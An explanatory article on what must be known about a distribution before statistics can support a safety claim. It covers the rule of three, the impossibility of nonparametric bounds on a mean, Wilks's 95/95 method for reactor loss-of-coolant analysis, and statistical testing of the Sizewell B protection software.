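# What Must Be Known About a Distribution Before Statistics Can Support a Safety Claim

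## What must be known before a statistic can support a safety claim

Statistical assurance is the use of data to show that a system causes harm rarely enough to be acceptable. The data might come from test runs of a reactor's shutdown software, a drug trial or the mileage of a fleet of cars. They cover only a small sample of the situations the system will meet, so the analyst must use the sample to draw conclusions about the rest. Those conclusions depend on the distribution behind the data, meaning the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Some methods work only if the analyst knows a good deal about the distribution, such as its shape or its largest possible value. Others work for any shape, provided the analyst drew the sample properly. A claim about how often a system fails requires far less knowledge of the distribution than a claim about how much harm it does on average.

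### Claims, cases and confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so only very rarely. They quantify "rarely", for example as no more than once in a million demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. They define assurance as the process of justifying that belief, so that it is rational to hold and highly likely to be confirmed by later experience. They distinguish this from making a system more reliable. A developer can halve a system's failure rate and still have no grounds for stating the rate. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, define assurance as the provision of justified confidence that an item has the relevant properties. "Provision"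 implies a second party, such as a regulator or a passenger, who receives the reasons and can examine them.

A complete safety claim names the system, the harm, the conditions of use and a rate, as in "on the journeys it will make on this line, the train's automatic brake fails less than once in 10,000 demands". An assurance case, which many industries call a safety case, is the structured argument that links the claim to its evidence and states its assumptions. For the brake, the evidence might be a long run of successful tests. The argument must also include the claims that the tests resembled real demands, that the testers would have noticed a weak response, and that nobody changed the brake afterwards. The test log supplies no evidence for any of these further claims.

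Safety claims usually limit a frequency because, as Bloomfield and Rushby explain, engineers generally understand risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency. If the severity is fixed, a limit on the frequency limits the risk. Much of the difficulty with average harm comes from dropping the condition that severity is fixed.

In the claim about the brake, "less than once in 10,000" describes the brake itself, while the "95% confidence" added by the assurance case describes the method that produced the bound. If many teams repeated the study, each with fresh data, at least 95% of them would get a correct bound. If nobody has tested a brake much, confidence in any claim about it can stay low even when the brake is excellent.

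Engineers in the Bayesian tradition begin with a probability distribution that expresses their prior beliefs about an unknown quantity. They update it with data and report a credible interval, a range that contains the quantity with 95% probability given those beliefs. Asaadi and colleagues use this approach for an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to estimate its position on the runway from camera images. They claim that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the runway centreline, and their "assurance measure" is the probability that it does, calculated from a model fitted to simulated taxi runs. The result is persuasive to people who accept the model and the prior beliefs. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) includes the same caveat about shared beliefs.

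### Counting failures

The simplest data are tests that end in a pass or a failure. Let p be the unknown probability that the system fails on a use drawn from its real conditions, and suppose that the testers draw n uses independently from those same conditions. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would still turn up 5% of the time:

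(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. The confidence level is 95% because, whenever the true failure rate is above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures is less than 5%. A team that follows the rule therefore makes a false claim in fewer than one study in twenty.

Doctors know the approximation as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever a paper reports a complication rate of zero, and stated it for samples of more than 30 patients. At n = 30, the exact bound is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%. At n = 300, the two differ by less than 0.01 percentage points.

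| Claimed failure rate | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| below 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |
| below 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests with no failures. One failure in n tests raises the 95% upper bound on the rate to about 4.7/n, so a plan that allows for one failure needs about 47,000 tests to support the same claim. The same data can also support a claim of a lower rate, but with less confidence. After 300 tests with no failures, a team can claim "less than once in 100" with 95% confidence, "less than once in 430" with 50%, or "less than once in 10,000" with 3%. If a report gives only the rate, readers can't tell which level of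 confidence it has.

The derivation assumes that the testers sampled from the real conditions, that the draws were independent, and that the verdict on each was right. It assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. The situations the system meets may follow any pattern, and failures may be spread thinly or concentrated in one unusual kind of use, because only the overall failure probability p enters the calculation. The same method works for any measured quantity if the analyst sets a threshold in advance and checks whether each observation exceeds it. For example, whether a loss exceeds a million is a pass/fail question, whatever the distribution of losses.

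The bound is only an upper limit, and the true rate may be far below it. Drug labels can mislead people who forget this. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance prescribes the rule of three for assigning a frequency to side effects that appear only after a drug reaches the market. If none of 3,000 trial patients had the side effect, the rule gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000, so the label can make a side effect that affects one patient in a million look much more common.

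Testing alone is impractical when the tolerable failure rate is very low. Bloomfield and Rushby write that engineers of critical control systems typically have to assure less than one failure in a billion demands. Running 3 billion failure-free tests at one per second would take 95 years. They conclude that testing has to be combined with a near-complete understanding of how the system works and how it could fail, which they consider currently infeasible for machine learning.

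### Why an average needs more

Counting failures treats them all alike. An insurer setting a premium, or a regulator weighing deaths against bruises, wants the average harm per use, which is the mean of the distribution of losses. The shape of that distribution matters a great deal for this average.

Suppose every use of system A causes a loss of 100 through wear and minor damage. System B is identical except that each use has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that causes a loss of 100 million. The disasters add 100 million ÷ 100,000 = 1,000 to the mean loss, raising it from 100 to about 1,100. If an analyst observes 1,000 uses of system B, the chance of seeing no disaster is 0.99999^1000, or about 99%. In that case every recorded loss is 100, so the sample mean is 100 and the sample standard deviation is zero. The analyst cannot tell from these data alone which system produced them.

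Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that no useful confidence interval for a mean is valid for every distribution. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) give a modern version in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. Suppose the data can take values with no upper or lower limit, and a method produces intervals that contain the true mean at least 95% of the time for every distribution with a finite mean. Then, whatever the data's actual distribution, the interval contains any given number at least 95% of the time, and its expected length is infinite.

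The proof builds on the example. A method that is valid for every distribution has to produce an interval containing 1,100 in at least 95% of studies of the disaster-prone system. But 99% of those studies yield exactly the data that the plain system would yield, so the interval has to contain 1,100 in at least 94% of studies of the plain system as well. If the disaster is instead a loss of 10 billion with a chance of 1 in 10 million per use, it still adds 1,000 to the mean, but 1,000 uses avoid it 99.99% of the time, and the 94% rises to 94.99%. Rarer and larger losses bring this figure as close to 95% as we like. The same construction can add a million or a trillion to the mean instead of 1,000, so the interval for the plain system has to cover all those values too.

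Because harm cannot fall below zero, Markov's inequality applies: a non-negative loss reaches 20 times its mean at most 5% of the time. A single observed loss, divided by 20, is therefore a valid 95% lower bound on the mean for any distribution of such losses. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) concludes from the theorem that, without further restrictions, a finite sample gives no nontrivial upper confidence bound for the mean of non-negative quantities. Data alone can therefore show that a system is dangerous on average, but not that it is safe on average. As Chen presents it, the theorem also covers studies in which the analyst decides along the way when to stop, so committing to sample for as long as necessary does not remove this limit.

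The t-test, the standard tool for questions about a mean, fails in the same way. It compares the sample mean with an estimate of that mean's error. Romano (2004), in *On Non‐parametric Testing, the Uniform Behaviour of the t‐test, and Related Problems*, deduces from the theorem that for most models without a fixed family of shapes, the t-test's size, meaning its worst false-alarm rate over all the distributions in the model, is one at every sample size. A test with a nominal rate of 5% can therefore give a false alarm almost every time. For example, suppose the net benefit of using a device is +0.00001 nearly every time and −0.99999 with a chance of 1 in 100,000. The average benefit is exactly zero. In 99% of studies with 1,000 uses, every observation is +0.00001, so the estimated error is zero and the t-test shows a benefit with a p-value of zero.

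Statisticians usually rely on the central limit theorem, under which the mean of a large enough sample has a nearly normal, bell-shaped distribution if the individual values have finite variance. How large the sample must be depends on the distribution of those values, and for every sample size there is some finite-variance distribution for which the approximation is poor. According to *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, an analyst in practice has to choose an approximate interval without precise information about such things. Distributions that make the approximation poor are contrived as models of people's heights, which biology limits, but much less so as models of harm, where a rare accident ordinarily appears as one enormous loss after a long run of small ones.

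### Outside knowledge that restores a bound

Whoever rules out the kilometre-tall man uses knowledge that did not come from the sample, and knowledge of that kind is the way out of the theorem. The most common form is a known maximum. In 1963 Wassily Hoeffding, a statistician, published an inequality for independent observations that all lie between two known limits a and b. The chance that the mean of n such observations exceeds the true mean by t or more is at most

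exp(−2nt² / (b − a)²),

and the same limit holds for a shortfall of t or more. Dividing an error probability α equally between the two directions gives a confidence interval:

sample mean ± (b − a) × √( ln(2/α) / 2n ).

It holds for every sample size and every distribution of values between a and b. Angelopoulos and colleagues base their intervals for bounded data on it.

A confidence interval based only on a known range can be very wide. Suppose the analyst of the disaster-prone system knows, perhaps from the replacement value of everything within reach, that no loss can exceed 100 million. With 1,000 uses, Hoeffding's 95% interval is the sample mean plus or minus 4.3 million. Narrowing it to plus or minus 1,000 would take more than 18 billion uses. The interval must be valid for the worst distribution in the range, so it is far wider than necessary for a mild one. *Empirical Bernstein and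 betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) discusses this drawback and considers an alternative, the empirical Bernstein interval, which is narrower when the observed values vary little. Substituting the sample variance for the true variance would not always give a valid interval, so the formula needs a correction that grows with the range (b − a) and shrinks with n. The known maximum therefore still affects the interval's width, however large n is.

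When no large losses have been observed, the rule of three gives a much tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality. If a threshold of 100 is fixed before looking at the data and none of 1,000 losses exceeds it, then with 95% confidence the chance of a larger loss is at most about 3 in 1,000. Since no loss can exceed 100 million, the mean is at most about 300,100, which is still more than 270 times the true mean of 1,100. Reducing the margin above the threshold from 300,000 to 1,000 would take 300,000 uses with no loss over 100, and in 95% of studies that large, the disaster-prone system would have at least one disaster.

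A known limit on the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, can take the place of a maximum. Chebyshev's inequality puts the sample mean within σ/√(αn) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − α, where σ is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. For the disaster-prone system, σ is about 316,000, so 1,000 uses give a margin of about 45,000 at 95%. Sharper estimators exist for heavy-tailed losses, but they need a similar limit. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) describes estimating a mean as provably impossible unless an upper bound on some moment (the average of some power of the quantity) is known beforehand. Symmetry would also be enough, because the mean of a symmetric distribution equals its median, which is easy to bound, but harm is almost never symmetric.

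The limit has to come from outside the data. Chen notes that, by Bahadur and Savage's reasoning, a sample gives no dependable upper limit on several quantities, including the variance and the largest possible value. In the example, the disaster-prone system has a true variance of 100 billion, but 99% of studies with 1,000 uses put it at zero. An engineer may get a limit from the kinetic energy of a train or the quantity of a toxic chemical on a site, and a lawyer may get one from a cap on liability. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) surveys existing one-sided bounds and finds that they still rely on a known finite upper limit, a variance parameter or a condition on the tail, the rare and extreme part of the distribution.

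### Two meanings of "robust"

People often recommend a "robust" statistic when they distrust their assumptions, but "robust" can refer to two largely unrelated properties.

In 1964 the Swiss statistician Peter Huber modelled data as a mixture. A fraction 1 − ε of the observations comes from the distribution of interest, G, and the remaining fraction ε comes from some other distribution, H, about which the analyst knows nothing. An estimate is robust in Huber's sense if it stays close to the centre of G whatever H may be. Its breakdown point is the fraction of bad values needed to move it arbitrarily far. For example, the values 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 have a mean and median of 5. Adding a single value of 1,000 raises the mean to 171 and the median to 5.5. One sufficiently extreme value can move the mean any distance, so its breakdown point is 0. The median's is 50%, the highest possible, because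 beyond one half nobody could tell which part of the data was the contamination. If 5% of the data are bad and all of them lie far above the centre of G, the median lands at the 52.6th percentile of G, which for a normal distribution is less than a tenth of a standard deviation from the centre.

In the other sense, which statisticians call distribution-free, a method is valid whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as the sampling assumptions hold. The rule of three is distribution-free but tolerates no contamination in the data. If a clerk records the only failure in 30,000 tests as a pass, the team will claim an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate when the data support a bound of only about 1 in 6,300.

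Huber's kind of robustness is a poor guide to safety when the extreme values are real. The median loss of the disaster-prone system is 100, the same as the plain system's. So is its trimmed mean, which discards a fixed percentage of values at each end before averaging. Both statistics describe a typical use correctly but leave out the disasters, which are the only difference between the systems. H, a nuisance in Huber's model, may be the accidents in safety work. Values produced by transcription errors or faulty sensors should lose their influence, but only after someone has established that they are errors. When the ozone hole first appeared over Antarctica, automatic screening set aside correct readings as outliers.

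### Six questions about the data

A stated confidence of 95% accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled. Doubt about the assumptions adds to the remaining 5%, and no calculation on the test data can remove it. Six questions reveal the assumptions.

1. Which population do the data describe? Asaadi and colleagues varied the weather in their flight simulator between clear and overcast and the hour between 7:30 in the morning and 2 in the afternoon, so their figure covers neither snow nor night. A bound for a whole population also gives no bound of equal strength for its parts. If 200 of 3,000 trial patients were elderly and none fell ill, the rule of three gives 1 in 1,000 for the trial as a whole and only 1 in 67 for the elderly. Some populations resist any complete description. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, use the term "open context" for an environment, such as a public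 road, that nobody can specify fully enough to say what the system should do in every condition.

2. How did the analysts draw the sample? The rule of three assumes that each situation enters the tests with the probability it has in use. Engineers write those probabilities down as an operational profile and draw tests from it. Suppose that a tenth of real uses take place at night, that the system fails on one night use in 100, and that every test took place by day. Then 30,000 clean tests seem to support a rate of 1 in 10,000 while the true rate is at least 1 in 1,000. More daytime tests would only make the team surer of the wrong figure.

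3. How dependent are the observations? Thirty thousand tests that consist of 1,000 scenarios, each run 30 times with trivial changes, may carry little more information than 1,000 tests. If the repeats always agree, the honest bound is 3 in 1,000, thirty times the advertised one. Full independence is not always necessary. Some methods need only exchangeability, which means that the order of the observations makes no difference to their joint probability.

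4. How heavy is the tail? For a count of failures the answer hardly matters. For an average of harms it can matter more than everything else. A tail is heavy when extremes become rare only slowly, more slowly than an exponential decline, and in the heavy-tailed distributions in common use a very large total usually comes from one very large value, with the others contributing little. An average from a sample that happens to lack such a value is too low, and nothing in the sample gives this away.

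5. How accurately did somebody measure the outcomes? A record of zero failures may reflect a safe system or an inattentive observer. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who meet a claim of zero events to ask how thorough the methods of detection were, and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. The size of the effect is easy to work out. If the testers notice only half of all failures, a clean run of n tests bounds the rate of noticed failures at 3/n and the rate of actual failures at 6/n. Instruments bring errors of their own: Rueß and Burton mention lens flare that distorts a video image and manhole covers that produce false radar echoes.

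6. How stable is all this over time? Tests describe the system and its surroundings as they were on the day. Developers update software, operators find new uses for it, and Rueß and Burton warn that the conditions of operation can drift into territory that the designers never considered. A trial that follows its patients for six months gives no bound at all on a side effect that takes two years to appear, however many patients it enrols. Nor does the rule of three contain any term for the passage of time, so the people who rely on an old bound have to find other evidence that the conditions behind it still hold.

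## How 59 computer runs bound the temperature of a reactor core

The uranium fuel in most power reactors sits in thin tubes of zirconium alloy, known as cladding. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, which engineers call a loss-of-coolant accident, the fuel keeps giving off heat, and the cladding can get hot enough to react with steam and turn brittle. The U.S. federal rule *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, published online in the eCFR, limits the calculated cladding temperature in such an accident to 2,200 °F (about 1,204 °C) and requires "a high level of probability" that a plant would stay within that limit.

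A computer code calculates the core temperature by simulating a pipe-break accident, since nobody breaks the pipes of a working reactor to measure it. The code needs many physical quantities whose exact values are unknown, such as heat transfer and friction coefficients. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* (Pál and Makai, 2002) treats the code as a black box. The same inputs always give the same temperature, so all the variation in the results comes from variation in the inputs. The analyst gives each uncertain input a probability distribution, and the code turns these into a distribution of temperatures. This gives the analyst more control over sampling than testers of real equipment usually have.

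The older approach was to calculate one deliberately pessimistic case. Pál and Makai object that in a complicated non-linear process it is often impossible to tell which case is pessimistic, and that two approximations that are each cautious alone may not be cautious together. However, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), the prescribed assumptions gave temperatures far above those expected in a real accident, and the resulting limits restricted how some plants could operate. In 1988 the NRC amended the rule to allow realistic calculations, provided the analyst also works out their uncertainty.

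### From 59 runs to a bound

The usual target is the 95th percentile, the temperature that 95% of the calculated results fall below. In 1941 the American statistician Samuel Wilks showed how to put an upper bound on a percentile without knowing the shape of the distribution:

1. Draw a value for every uncertain input from its distribution, and run the code once.
2. Repeat with fresh, independent draws until there are n temperatures.
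3. Take the largest as the bound.

Each run has a 95% chance of landing below the 95th percentile, wherever that percentile lies. All n runs land below it with probability 0.95^n. In every other case at least one run lands above it, and so the largest does too. The confidence that the largest result exceeds the 95th percentile is therefore

1 − 0.95^n.

The chance that the largest result exceeds at least 95% of the temperatures the code would produce is 94.9% with 58 runs and 95.2% with 59. If the largest of 59 results is 2,050 °F, the analyst can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of those temperatures lie below 2,050 °F. Engineers call this the 95/95 criterion, where the first number is the share of temperatures covered and the second is the confidence level. The arithmetic is the same as for the 3/n rule, except that the threshold comes from the data.

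The calculation starts from a pipe that has already broken, so neither number is the probability of an accident. A 95/95 result allows up to one calculated outcome in twenty to lie above the bound. Safety also depends on such breaks being rare, and the 59 runs provide no evidence about that.

Statisticians call the sorted results order statistics, and the second or third largest can serve as the bound as well. The second largest lies above the 95th percentile unless none or only one of the runs does, so the confidence becomes

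1 − 0.95^n − n × 0.05 × 0.95^(n−1),

which reaches 95% at 93 runs. The third largest needs 124. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* describes the trade-off: *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) notes that a lower-ranked result makes the estimate vary less from one sample to the next, at the price of a larger sample. The benefit shows when the bound is compared with a fixed limit.

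| Result used as the bound | Runs needed for 95/95 | Chance of passing if 1% of temperatures exceed the limit | Chance of passing if 6% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 59 | 55% | 2.6% |
| Second largest | 93 | 76% | 2.2% |
| Third largest | 124 | 87% | 1.9% |

The criterion allows the temperature to exceed the limit in up to 5% of cases, so a design that exceeds it in 1% of cases easily meets the criterion. With 59 runs, that design still fails the test nearly half the time, because a single result above the limit is enough to fail it. The extra runs mainly make good designs more likely to pass and barely change the odds for bad ones.

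Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, simulated how much the bound can vary between sets of runs. They drew 58 values from a skewed distribution with a 95th percentile of 27.7, and the largest was 45. In 1,000 further sets of 58, the largest value ranged from 22.6 to 132 and exceeded 45 in 224 sets. They call this variation a "remarkable weakness" of the 95/95 approach, and prove that for any continuous distribution, a second set of the same size has an even chance of producing a larger maximum than the first. But the method is meant only to bound the 95th percentile, and the largest value was above 27.7 in 949 of the 1,000 sets, as the formula predicts. Their result is better read as a warning against treating the largest of 59 runs as the worst that could happen.

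The sign test, which they recommend instead, counts how many runs stay below the limit. For a limit fixed beforehand, it leads to the same conclusion as Wilks's method, because the second largest of 93 results is below 2,200 °F exactly when at most one run reaches that limit. Switching to the sign test therefore doesn't make the conclusion more stable, but adding runs does.

### What the runs cannot check

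Wilks's method requires independent draws, the right input distributions and a correct code, but it does not require knowing the shape of the output distribution. Conformal prediction, which also works from ranks, does not require the shape either.

A random-number generator supplies the independent draws, but the input distributions are much harder to obtain. Pál and Makai write that engineering data "are usually not accompanied by probability distributions", and that quantities internal to the model usually come from curve fitting, which generally gives no distribution either. Two such quantities, wall roughness and the number of droplets per unit volume, had a considerable effect on the water levels that Guba and Trosztel calculated with ATHLET, a code widely used in licensing.

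Suppose that, with the right input ranges, the calculated temperature would follow a bell curve centred on 1,800 °F with a standard deviation of 300 °F. About 9% of outcomes would then exceed the 2,200 °F limit. An analyst who makes the input ranges too narrow might halve the standard deviation to 150 °F. Only 0.4% of outcomes would then exceed the limit, and a set of 59 runs would pass 80% of the time. Extra runs would not expose the mistake, because they would all use the same narrow ranges.

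French studies of a break in a pipe of intermediate size show two ways to handle uncertainty about the input distributions. According to *An information geometry approach for robustness analysis in uncertainty quantification* (2020), these distributions can come from data and expert knowledge, or from working backwards from experimental results. Its method alters the distributions and measures how far the estimated percentile moves, which shows which guesses matter but not which are right. *The ICSCREAM methodology* (2020) searches for the values of certain "scenario" inputs that make the outcome worst. These inputs need a range but no distribution, so the analyst has one fewer guess to defend for each, but the result is somewhat pessimistic.

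The 1989 guide recommends that analysts check the code's predictions against experiments at several scales, but it acknowledges gaps in those experiments. Test facilities are usually much smaller than reactors, and most of the large integrated tests use electrically heated rods, so they don't test the heat from radioactive decay or the reaction between cladding and water. The guide recommends estimating these uncertainties separately and adding them to the total. That total doesn't account for an error nobody has thought of, which would shift all 59 results together.

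Even a perfect code could only show whether the temperature stays below 2,200 °F, a limit that rests on separate evidence. NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria*, a proposal to revise the limits, cited research that had found new ways for cladding to become brittle in these accidents.

### Several limits at once

Besides temperature, the federal rule limits oxidation to 17% of the cladding's thickness and hydrogen production to 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. If an analyst takes the highest temperature and the highest oxidation from the same 59 runs, each is a valid 95/95 bound on its own, but the confidence that at least 95% of outcomes stay below both can be as low as 80%.

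Guba, Makai and Pál addressed the case of several outputs in a 2003 journal article, and Pál and Makai give a formula that holds however the outputs depend on one another. Upper bounds on two outputs need 93 runs and upper bounds on three need 124, the same numbers needed to use the second or third largest value of a single output as its bound. In 2005 Pál and Makai criticised a 1990 report by Krzykacz, written for the German reactor-safety organisation GRS, for giving run numbers that are correct only when the outputs are independent. They also wrote that a 2003 article by Wallis misinterprets the statistics.

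Their illustration uses 100 simulated runs with two outputs, each of which violated its limit in two runs. From either output alone, an analyst can claim with 95% confidence that it complies at least 93.8% of the time. But the four violations occurred in four different runs, so the figure for both outputs complying together is only 91.1%. Separate checks would not be enough even if the outputs were independent, because two independent outputs that each comply 95% of the time both comply only about 90% of the time.

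The number of runs needed depends on the claim. If the limits are fixed in advance, 59 runs are enough for any number of outputs, provided that every run meets every limit. Each run is then a single pass or fail, so dependence between the outputs makes no difference. The sign test for several outputs that Pál and Makai recommend works this way. The larger numbers apply when the analyst takes the bounds from the results and quotes them, as in "the temperature stays below 2,050 °F and the oxidation below 9%". A licence requires the first kind of claim, but an engineer who wants to know how much margin remains will want these bounds.

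According to the 1989 guide, the other limits depend strongly on temperature, so applicants might not need to treat them separately if they show that a plant that meets the temperature limit at the 95% level also meets the others with at least the same probability.

### Repeating the runs until they pass

A team whose good design fails a set of 59 runs may reasonably blame bad luck and run another set, but a team with a bad design can do the same.

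Let the 2,200 °F limit lie at the 94th percentile, so that 6% of outcomes exceed it and the design does not meet the criterion. One set of 59 runs passes it wrongly with probability 0.94^59, or 2.6%. If the team makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.026)^10 = 23%.

After 27 attempts, the chance of getting at least one successful set is better than even. A regulator who receives only that set sees 59 clean runs and a valid calculation, and cannot tell from the file that the other sets exist. The 95% confidence applies only if the team runs one set and accepts the result, which this team did not do.

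The discarded runs are evidence that the design exceeds the limit too often. Ten sets make 590 runs, of which about 35 would be expected to exceed the limit. A single 95/95 test on all 590 runs allows no more than 20 to do so, and the design would pass it well under 1% of the time. A team that expects to need several attempts can instead plan for them by using larger sets. With 103 runs per set, the chance of a wrong pass across ten attempts stays below 5%. Either way, the team has to fix the number of runs, the rank of the result used as the bound and the number of attempts before the first run, and keep a record of every set.

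An operator can have an honest reason to repeat an analysis, such as an error in the code. Under the federal rule, the operator must estimate the effect of every code change and every error found. A change of more than 50 °F in the calculated peak temperature is significant, and the operator must report it within 30 days with a schedule for a new analysis or other action. A new set of random draws could move the largest result that much by chance. If the operator instead reruns the corrected code on the original 59 sets of inputs, any difference comes from the correction.

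### What regulators accept

The NRC's 1989 guide accepts a 95% probability of staying within the limits, chiefly because that level was already standard in related calculations. It states that the true distribution of the peak temperature "is unknown". One approach it accepts is to choose a shape for the distribution, justify it with data, and calculate the 95% point from it. If the shape is normal, the analyst may add two standard deviations to the mean. Only 1.64 are needed to reach the 95th percentile, and the excess makes up for doubt about the distribution. This approach requires no confidence level. The guide also allows techniques that treat the uncertainty in more detail, such as Wilks's method, and these may need a confidence level. Whichever technique the analyst uses, the guide calls for a justification of each input's assumed distribution and range.

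In 2022 Ralph Meyer petitioned the NRC to drop the temperature and oxidation limits from the rule. The NRC refused in July 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Says No to Nuclear Cooling Rule Changes, Keeps Status Quo* (2025). On 17 July 2026 the rule still contained the 2,200 °F limit, and its most recent listed amendment was from 2007.

On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed an overhaul of reactor licensing that covers new fuels and risk-informed alternatives to prescriptive requirements, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commission to review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. Separate draft guidance, open for comment until December 2025, would let applicants leave some pipe-break locations out of the standard accident analysis, according to PolicyRisk. The statistical method would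 stay the same, but a 95/95 result would cover different breaks, because the 59 runs include only those the analyst has to simulate.

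## Testing the protection software of the Sizewell B reactor

When a reactor's cooling fails, a protection system must detect the failure and stop the chain reaction, which engineers call tripping the reactor. At Sizewell B, a pressurised-water reactor on the Suffolk coast of England that started up in 1995, the primary protection system uses software to read temperature, pressure and neutron flux sensors and trip the reactor when the readings leave a safe range. According to Hansard (1989), the official record of the British Parliament, a minister told MPs that this system would protect against all faults and that a secondary system without computers would cover the more likely ones.

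Some computer specialists were uneasy about the software. The British Computer Society wrote an open letter about it, and The Independent quoted Brian Wichmann, acting chairman of the society's safety-critical software group, asking "if 100,000 lines of code can be relied upon". A manager at Nuclear Electric, the plant's operator, replied that the reactor's safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly.

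The safety case needed a figure for the software's reliability. Engineers measure this as the probability of failure on demand, where a demand is a set of plant conditions that calls for a safe shutdown. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the target as 1 in 1,000 for the primary system and 1 in 10,000 for the secondary.

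### Five thousand simulated demands

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe how a utility set out to show that its protection software met the 1 in 1,000 target. They do not name the reactor, but Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, give the same target and number of demands for Sizewell B. The licence rested on qualitative arguments, and the utility volunteered the statistical test as separate evidence.

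The utility owned a simulator that produced the sensor readings an accident would cause over time. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, give loss of coolant, pump failure and control-rod failure as typical events. Each changes temperature, pressure, coolant flow and neutron flux differently. The testers fed the simulated readings to the protection system one accident at a time. Each response was fairly easy to judge because every simulated accident should end in a trip. Littlewood and Wright write that the simulated demands were agreed to be statistically representative of real ones, and that everyone accepted that the testers could judge each response correctly. The final figure depends on both assumptions.

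The full system has four divisions and trips the reactor when two of them signal a trip, but only one division was available for the statistical tests. This is a smaller limitation than it seems, because a program fails every time it receives a sequence of inputs that triggers a fault, so four copies that receive the same inputs fail together. Extra copies protect against broken hardware but not against a mistake in the code. The randomness in the test comes entirely from the demands, so the failure probability is the probability that an accident produces inputs the program handles wrongly.

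The plan required 5,000 demands without a failure. The calculation behind the rule of three, with 99% confidence in place of 95%, gives the minimum for a target of 1 in 1,000:

n = ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) ≈ 4,603.

A run of 4,603 demands without a failure gives 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, and a run of 5,000 gives 99.3%. Bishop and Povyakalo write in their 2020 paper that the final version of the Sizewell B system received 5,000 simulated demands to support the claim at 99% confidence, the level the British nuclear regulator recommends. If the system had failed once, the test would not have supported the claim at that level, because 99% confidence with one failure requires 6,636 demands.

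The test often rejects a good system, as a set of 59 core-temperature runs does. A program that fails on 1 demand in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has a 10% chance of completing 4,603 demands without a failure.

If a failure did occur, the regulator would insist on removing the fault before any further test. The simplest rule would then be to treat the repaired program as new and require another 4,602 clean runs (the Bayesian calculation that Littlewood and Wright use needs one run fewer than the classical one). They object that this rule ignores the evidence from the failure. An early failure is a reason to doubt the whole development, and repeated attempts make a bad system more likely to pass, just as they do with sets of 59 runs. Under their rule, a program that has failed once needs 6,635 demands in total, whenever the failure came. If it came on the 1,000th demand, the repaired program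 needs 5,635 more clean runs. If it came on the 4,602nd, 2,033 are enough. Their calculation assumes that the repair did not introduce a worse fault.

### The operational profile

For a protection system, the operational profile lists the kinds of accident that can call on it and the probability of each. May, Hughes and Lunn (1995), in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*, stress that a plant model must produce inputs that the plant could have produced, and in the right proportions. According to a case study in REF 2021, a British assessment of university research, the hard problems of statistical testing are simulating things like reactor accidents and defining tests that amount to a random sample, while the statistics present little difficulty.

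Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) calculated how much a wrong demand profile can weaken a bound on failure probability. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests covering five classes of demand. The testers believe that one class makes up 0.2% of real demands, so they give it six tests. If the profile is right, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 1 in 1,000. However, a system that failed on 39% of demands in the rare class would still pass all six of those tests 5% of the time. If that class actually makes up 10.2% of demands, a system with the same test results could fail on 0.102 × 0.39, or 4%, of all demands, which is 40 times the original bound.

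For any profile, their approximate bound at 95% confidence is 3 × p/n for the worst class, where p is the class's true share of demands and n is the number of tests it received. Testers can therefore buy protection by adding tests where n is small:

| Test plan | Total tests | Worst 95% bound if one class is up to 10 percentage points more common than assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in proportion to the assumed profile | 3,000 | 40 in 1,000 |
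| 300 extra tests for the rare class | 3,300 | 2.3 in 1,000 |
| 300 extra tests for every class | 4,500 | 1 in 1,000 |

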